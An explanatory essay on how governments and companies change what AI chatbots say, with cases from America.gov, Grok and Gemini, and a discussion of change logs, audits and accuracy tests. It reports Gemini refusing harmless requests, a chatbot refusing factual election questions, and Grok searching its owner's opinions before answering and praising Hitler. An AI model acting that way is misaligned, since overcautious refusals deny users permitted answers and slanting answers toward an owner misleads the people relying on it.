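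*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes rewards built from written criteria with adjustable weights, tested partly on 2,000 political questions. An overseer could inspect these weights to see whether the system is rewarded for agreeing with the user, which is difficult with an ordinary reward model. But whoever sets the weights could also deliberately bias the system.

The justice department buys its system, so it cannot choose the raters. It can ask the supplier how the raters were recruited and whether they checked sources. It can also ask the system the same factual questions with user profiles from each party and count how often the answers change. But the supplier may train on officials' thumbs-up ratings, and officials who dislike the handgun finding could then teach the system to deny it without overriding anything. The contract should bar the supplier from training on those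 ratings until someone has checked the rated answers against the department's standard of truth.

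## Deciding who may change what an AI says, and on what grounds

An elected government needs the power to change the AI systems it runs, because some of their answers will be wrong. It can also use that power to remove a correct answer that embarrasses it, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a change fixed an error or removed a correct answer. A reasonable compromise is to leave the power with people who answer to voters, but make them record each change, give a reason for it and let independent testers measure its effect on accuracy.

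### Five ways to change an answer

Suppose the governor wants the justice department's system to stop reporting that the handgun ban reduced violent crime. The quickest way is to add a line to its system prompt telling it not to discuss gun laws. The department could also remove the studies that support the ban from the sources the system consults, and the system might then truthfully report that it had found no evidence. A separate program that filters questions and answers could block any that mention handguns. The supplier could train the model further on examples that cast doubt on such bans. Or the department could switch to another supplier. All five changes are deliberate, whereas raters' preferences can shift a model's answers without anyone intending it.

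The times in the table are rough.

| What changes | Time to take effect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes | Nothing, unless the operator publishes the prompt or a user extracts it |
| Sources | Hours to days | Missing citations, if the system cites its sources |
| Filter | Minutes to hours | A refusal, but not the reason for it |
| Further training | Days to months | Different answers, if someone kept the old ones |
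| Supplier | Months, or minutes if the system already uses two suppliers' models | Usually a public contract |

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, but new instructions or further training can replace one confident answer with another without the user noticing.

Operators who choose an AI's sources do not always control its answers. In August 2025 Truth Social, President Trump's social network, introduced an AI search tool that relied heavily on conservative outlets such as Fox News, yet the tool contradicted him. Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs* quotes answers in which it called his claims of a stolen election unfounded and reported that Americans pay most of the cost of his tariffs. In an article carried by Newstalk ZB, an academic named Karpf said powerful people can insist that the past was different but cannot change what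 archives already hold. That is less reassuring when the operator also writes the archive, as a government does when its chatbot relies on official web pages.

Choosing a supplier can mean giving up all control of the answers. The Trump administration's website for its new dietary guidelines sends visitors with questions to Grok, according to GovExec's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026). Musk's company can change the answers without asking the government.

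### The America.gov chatbot

President Trump launched the America.gov chatbot on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*) and uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. At the launch, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to connect many of their services to the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*).

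Reporters soon found that the America.gov chatbot contradicted Trump. In *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, Weissert (2026) reports that its answers to the Associated Press on the first day stated that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming comes largely from human greenhouse-gas emissions. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale found that the chatbot also contradicted Trump on grocery prices and investment. Democrats publicised the answers, and Senator Adam Schiff posted one with the comment that someone in the administration had finally given a straight answer.

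The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer political questions, and it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. At about 9.15 the next morning, a reporter for Axios asked who had won in 2020, and the chatbot refused to provide "political commentary, including election results". It told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time Lotz (2026) published *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that afternoon, the chatbot was again giving the Axios reporter answers like those from just after the launch.

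Reports conflict on how far the refusals went. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) relays Dale's account that on 30 September the chatbot would no longer answer his question about inflation or questions on many other topics. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that when the news agency AFP asked about inflation the same day, the chatbot replied that official figures did not support Trump's claim of the "worst inflation ever".

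The White House told reporters that it would keep updating the site to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources", which does not explain the refusals. Experts offered several innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former technology official at the federal personnel office, told Axios that a question about an election result may be close to what a model treats as too political, so that it answers or refuses by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle such questions differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so two people asking the same question at the same moment could get different answers, one old and one new. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the system's guardrails might also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

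Nobody had established the cause when these reports appeared. Fortune blamed the White House in its headline for the Associated Press story, while AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed anything.

Stored answers can explain why a change reached some users before others, but not why the chatbot first produced a refusal. Chance fits the mixed results of 30 September better, and reporters could have tested for it by asking the same question many times. If the chatbot refused 3 times in 50 on one day and 40 times in 50 on the next, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Even then, the cause might be a supplier's routine update to a filter rather than an order from the White House.

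A government can also have good reason to keep a chatbot that handles passports and benefits out of political arguments. Such a rule is fair if it applies regardless of which side an answer favors. A tester could ask the chatbot who won the elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. All three results are in the same official records, so if it refused to answer only about 2020, that would suggest someone wanted to spare Trump embarrassment.

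An administration could also change the chatbot's answers by editing the government pages it draws on. In December 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency removed fossil fuels from its web page on the causes of climate change. When America.gov launched, it still gave the scientific answer, citing federal climate-science pages. If agencies rewrote those pages too, the chatbot could report official sources faithfully and still mislead people.

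### Grok and its owner

The owner of a private chatbot can change its answers more freely than a government can, and Elon Musk has done so openly. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). An xAI co-founder said that the change was "obviously not in line with our values" and that the company had reversed it once users reported it (The Decoder, 2025).

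In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. xAI blamed a second unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's system prompts. Few large AI companies published theirs at the time, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

In June a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk called this objectively false but gave no figures. He said Grok was repeating established media and that he was working on it. Most counts of political killings in that period attribute more deaths to the right, though counts of violent incidents depend heavily on which incidents researchers class as political. Musk also said he would use a new version of Grok to rewrite all human knowledge and then train on the result.

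In early July xAI told Grok to treat media opinions as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness. According to WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, xAI later blamed outdated code containing other instructions, including one to be "maximally based", slang for holding strong opinions even if they are troubling.

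The New York Times compared versions of Grok on 41 political questions. By 11 July, its answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Users found that the newest model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company, and added an instruction to reason independently.

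Musk wanted Grok to stop giving particular answers, but the new instructions affected its replies on many subjects. An operator that tests only the answers it meant to change will miss such side effects. Publishing the prompts let outsiders see the new line appear and disappear, but the instructions that xAI eventually blamed were not the ones outsiders had noticed.

### Two cases in which the critics were right

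In February 2024 users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and it showed some of them as black or Asian. It also produced popes, Vikings and American founders of the wrong race or sex. Conservatives accused Google of putting diversity ahead of history, and on this point they were correct. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people because image generators had often produced stereotypes. It had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Google stopped it from producing pictures of people within weeks of its launch and began restoring the feature about six months later.

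Some of those critics may have cared mainly about defending their own side, but an overseer who dismissed their complaints for that reason would have kept a faulty system running.

The second case involved Grok, which gave false information about state ballot deadlines after Biden withdrew from the 2024 election. Five secretaries of state, four Democrats and one Republican, wrote to Musk to complain. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot then began directing people to an official voting website before answering election questions. In both cases the critics could point to an error that anyone could check, whereas Musk cited no such error when he objected to the answer on political violence.

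### US rules for AI that the government buys

The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that Trump signed that July, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms and does not correct the fault in a reasonable time can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its system.

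The order cites the image generator to support its case, without naming Google. It states that the government should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology, but should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to others. It lets suppliers meet the neutrality condition by disclosing material such as their system prompts.

The demand for truthfulness would protect the handgun finding, whichever party disliked it. But agencies decide whether a model has broken the rules, and the order names only one side's ideology. Its definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a model correctly reports an experiment in which employers replied less often to otherwise identical applications when the applicant's name was common among black Americans. Officials could disagree about whether to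 call that answer truthful or DEI. A supplier afraid of losing its contract might make the model vague on the subject before anyone complained.

The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Critics have some reason to doubt that officials will apply the order evenly, since Trump said at the time that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). So far, little evidence suggests that the order has changed most products. Brookings tested seven chatbots on political quizzes and found that, apart from Grok, they had not shifted much in response to politics in Washington. That test would not reveal changes to the versions that companies supply only to the government.

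In December 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents about a model and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, a description of what the filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the supplier made to comply with the rules of a US state or a foreign country. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

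These disclosures could help an agency discover that a supplier has slanted a model. But they go to the agency, and the guidance does not require an agency to publish the instructions it writes itself. It would not have required the government to explain the refusals on America.gov. It also does not require anyone to check whether a reported answer was wrong before the supplier changes it, so officials could use the complaints process to remove a correct finding.

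In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the aim of the guidance but objects to letting suppliers test their own models and receive the complaints about them. Agencies need to revise existing contracts only as far as practicable. Hickok also notes that the government kept expanding its use of Grok after civil society groups complained that it was neither objective nor neutral.

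### The FTC's proposal on political bias

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, proposed a policy statement that would treat some hidden political slants in AI systems as deception. It argues that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at the truth, so a company that secretly trains a model to distort facts for ideological reasons is deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law (quoted in PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026).

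The proposal singles out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. Colorado had already repealed the original version (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), but the FTC also criticises the replacement because it can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes.

Such a rule could protect an accurate but unwelcome answer. A supplier that quietly trained its model to deny the handgun finding would risk prosecution. But the law firm Reed Smith explains that a company can avoid the charge by disclosing clearly and repeatedly that its system puts other objectives first. The proposal would leave companies free to slant their models as long as they did it openly.

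The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC would have to judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and that this would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. It also warns that vague rules make it easier for officials to put improper pressure on developers. That worry is stronger because Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025.

A state investigation shows how a power to change what an AI says about facts could extend to matters of opinion. The Missouri Attorney General's Office investigated whether chatbots had deceived consumers after several were asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism and put Trump last. The office pointed to his support for Israel. Such a ranking depends on which actions a person thinks matter most, so no standard of accuracy can settle it.

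When the FTC opened the consultation, it did not say whether or when it would issue a final version. It took comments until 31 July 2026. Another law firm, BCLP, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give.

### China's content rules

China explicitly requires AI output to be politically acceptable. Under measures in force since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms the country's image. Providers must also make answers more accurate and reliable, but a true answer that breaks the political rules is still illegal.

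A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test for compliance. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so the model has to discuss those subjects acceptably rather than block everything political. The standard also bars companies from training on any source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

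Chinese officials say these controls protect national security and social stability and keep false or harmful information from the public. The rules are public and give companies clearer instructions than the American order does, but they would still remove many accurate answers. When users asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, it declined to discuss them. An independent accuracy test could document the omission, but the law would give nobody grounds to restore the answer.

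### Change logs and tests before and after a change

A change log for the justice department's system would record what changed, when, who asked for it and why. It should cover sources, filters and model versions as well as the system prompt, because an operator who has to publish only the prompt can make an embarrassing change elsewhere without disclosing it. Some entries may need to stay private for a time, such as those describing a filter against instructions for making weapons, which would be easier to evade if everyone could read it. An auditor can see those entries immediately and check that security was the real reason for withholding them.

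A log of instructions does not reveal what they did to the answers. For that, the department needs a fixed set of questions, with answers that experts from both camps have agreed on, to put to the system before and after each change. Suppose that it asks 100 questions whose correct answers please the governor's party and 100 whose correct answers embarrass it. These are invented results for a new instruction to avoid controversial subjects:

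| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that please the party | 90 correct, 10 wrong | 90 correct, 10 wrong |
| Answers that embarrass the party | 90 correct, 10 wrong | 38 correct, 2 wrong, 60 refused |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 90% | 91% |

The change removed 52 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, all on questions that embarrass the party. The system's accuracy nevertheless appears to improve slightly, because 128 of the 140 answers it still gives are correct. The tester therefore has to report refusals separately from answers and compare the two sets.

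Smaller changes need a statistical test. If 12 answers go from right to wrong and 3 go from wrong to right, the change has probably done harm. A split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time if the change were equally likely to move an answer in either direction. Since a chatbot can answer the same question differently by chance, the tester should ask each question several times and compare the usual answers.

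The tester should keep some questions secret, or the operator could correct only the answers it knows will be tested and leave the rest distorted. The department should also store the old answers and, if the contract allows, the old version of the system. Without the old version, nobody can later test how it handled a subject that the original questions left out.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

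An independent auditor could run these tests and read the private parts of the log, but a government that dislikes the results might dismiss the auditor. Statistical agencies have some experience of this problem, because they regularly publish figures that embarrass the governments that fund them.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces its publication dates in advance and explains its methods and revisions. Career staff compile the monthly employment figures, and the bureau's commissioner does not see them until they are final. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term,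 called the dismissal groundless.

The administration's defenders had a fair complaint about the data. The revisions were unusually large, and the share of employers answering the survey had fallen from about 60% before the pandemic to about 43%. A government could respond by paying for a better survey. The bureau revises its first estimates when late replies arrive, so a large revision is not evidence of fraud.

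McEntarfer was dismissed despite her four-year term and the Senate's vote of 86 to 8 to confirm her. The bureau's procedures proved more durable. Its deputy took over, and on 5 September it reported that only 22,000 jobs had been added in August and that employment had fallen in June, so the figures remained unwelcome at least in the month after the dismissal. Slower damage is still possible, since staff who saw her dismissed may become reluctant to publish bad news, and a president can keep trying to appoint someone more compliant.

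For an AI system, this suggests relying less on one protected official and more on routines that are hard to interrupt without anyone noticing. The auditor could publish test results on fixed dates, using a method that outsiders can repeat. A missed date would be public evidence of a problem. Universities or newspapers, which a government cannot dismiss, could also run their own tests, as the New York Times did with Grok.

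### Whether protecting accuracy also protects mistakes

A stronger safeguard would forbid any change to the system without the approval of an independent board. But corrections would then need approval too, and a voter who receives a false ballot deadline cannot wait a month for the board to meet. The rule would also shift authority from people whom voters can remove to board members whom they cannot. Those members might share the developers' outlook and see nothing wrong with a slanted answer.

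An invented example shows what the choice between a review board and a public log depends on. An operator proposes 20 changes on 1 January, some correcting errors and others removing accurate answers. A board takes 30 days to rule on them, and blocks four fifths of the removals but also one fifth of the corrections. With a public log, all the changes take effect at once, and critics get some of the removals reversed after ten days. The table shows the total number of days in the year, added across all 20 answers, on which an answer is wrong or missing.

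| | 15 corrections, 5 removals | 5 corrections, 15 removals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval board | 1,790 | 1,490 |
| Public log, critics reverse no removals | 1,825 | 5,475 |
| Public log, critics reverse half | 938 | 2,813 |
| Public log, critics reverse all | 50 | 150 |

In the first column, the board delays 12 corrections by 30 days, blocks 3 for the whole year and lets one removal through for the last 335 days:

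(12 × 30) + (3 × 365) + (1 × 335) = 1,790

The log does better than the board when most changes are corrections, even if critics rarely succeed. If most changes are removals, critics would have to get about three quarters of them reversed for the log to do as well.

Publicity sometimes leads an operator to correct a problem. xAI reversed the instruction protecting Musk and Trump after users exposed it, and Google withdrew its faulty image feature. Publicity is less effective when an operator is proud of a change or has supporters who like it, and it did not save McEntarfer's job. If an operator repeatedly removes accurate answers and ignores the criticism, a legislature has good reason to consider a board, despite the drawbacks.

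The argument from democratic authority also supports publishing changes. If the governor secretly has the handgun finding removed, voters cannot hold the governor responsible for it. A public log leaves the governor in charge and lets voters judge the decision.

### Keeping the power but showing its use

The safeguards differ in how far they limit an elected government:

| Safeguard | Can the government still change the system? | Main weakness |
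|---|---|---|
| Published instructions and change log | Yes | Shows what the operator did, but not its effect on answers |
| Accuracy tests before and after | Yes, whatever the result | Depends on who chooses the questions |
| Independent audit | Yes, if the auditor can only report | The government may dismiss or stop paying the auditor |
| Auditor whom the government cannot dismiss | Yes, but it cannot silence the auditor | A biased or incompetent auditor is hard to remove |
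| Approval board | Only with the board's consent | Delays or blocks corrections |

The justice department could adopt the first three without giving up any authority over the system. Anyone who wanted a change would have to request it in writing and give a ground that others can check. Evidence of a factual error would be a good ground, as would a missing fact or a new law. The governor could also exclude gun policy from the system's job, but the exclusion would have to cover findings that suit the governor's party as well. Harm to the party's reputation would not be an acceptable ground.

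Urgent corrections should take effect immediately. The operator could remove a false ballot deadline within minutes, log the change the same day and test it afterwards. If the test shows that the change made answers less accurate, the governor should have to reverse it or publish a reason for keeping it. A change that reduces accuracy could therefore stay in place, which is a drawback of leaving the decision with an elected official.

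Officials may try to avoid the log by telephoning the supplier. The contract can require the supplier to record such calls, but a company that wants the contract renewed has little reason to complain about them. The company may also guess what the governor wants and change the model without a call. A log of requests would not capture that, so the department should run its accuracy tests on a regular schedule as well as after every change it knows about.
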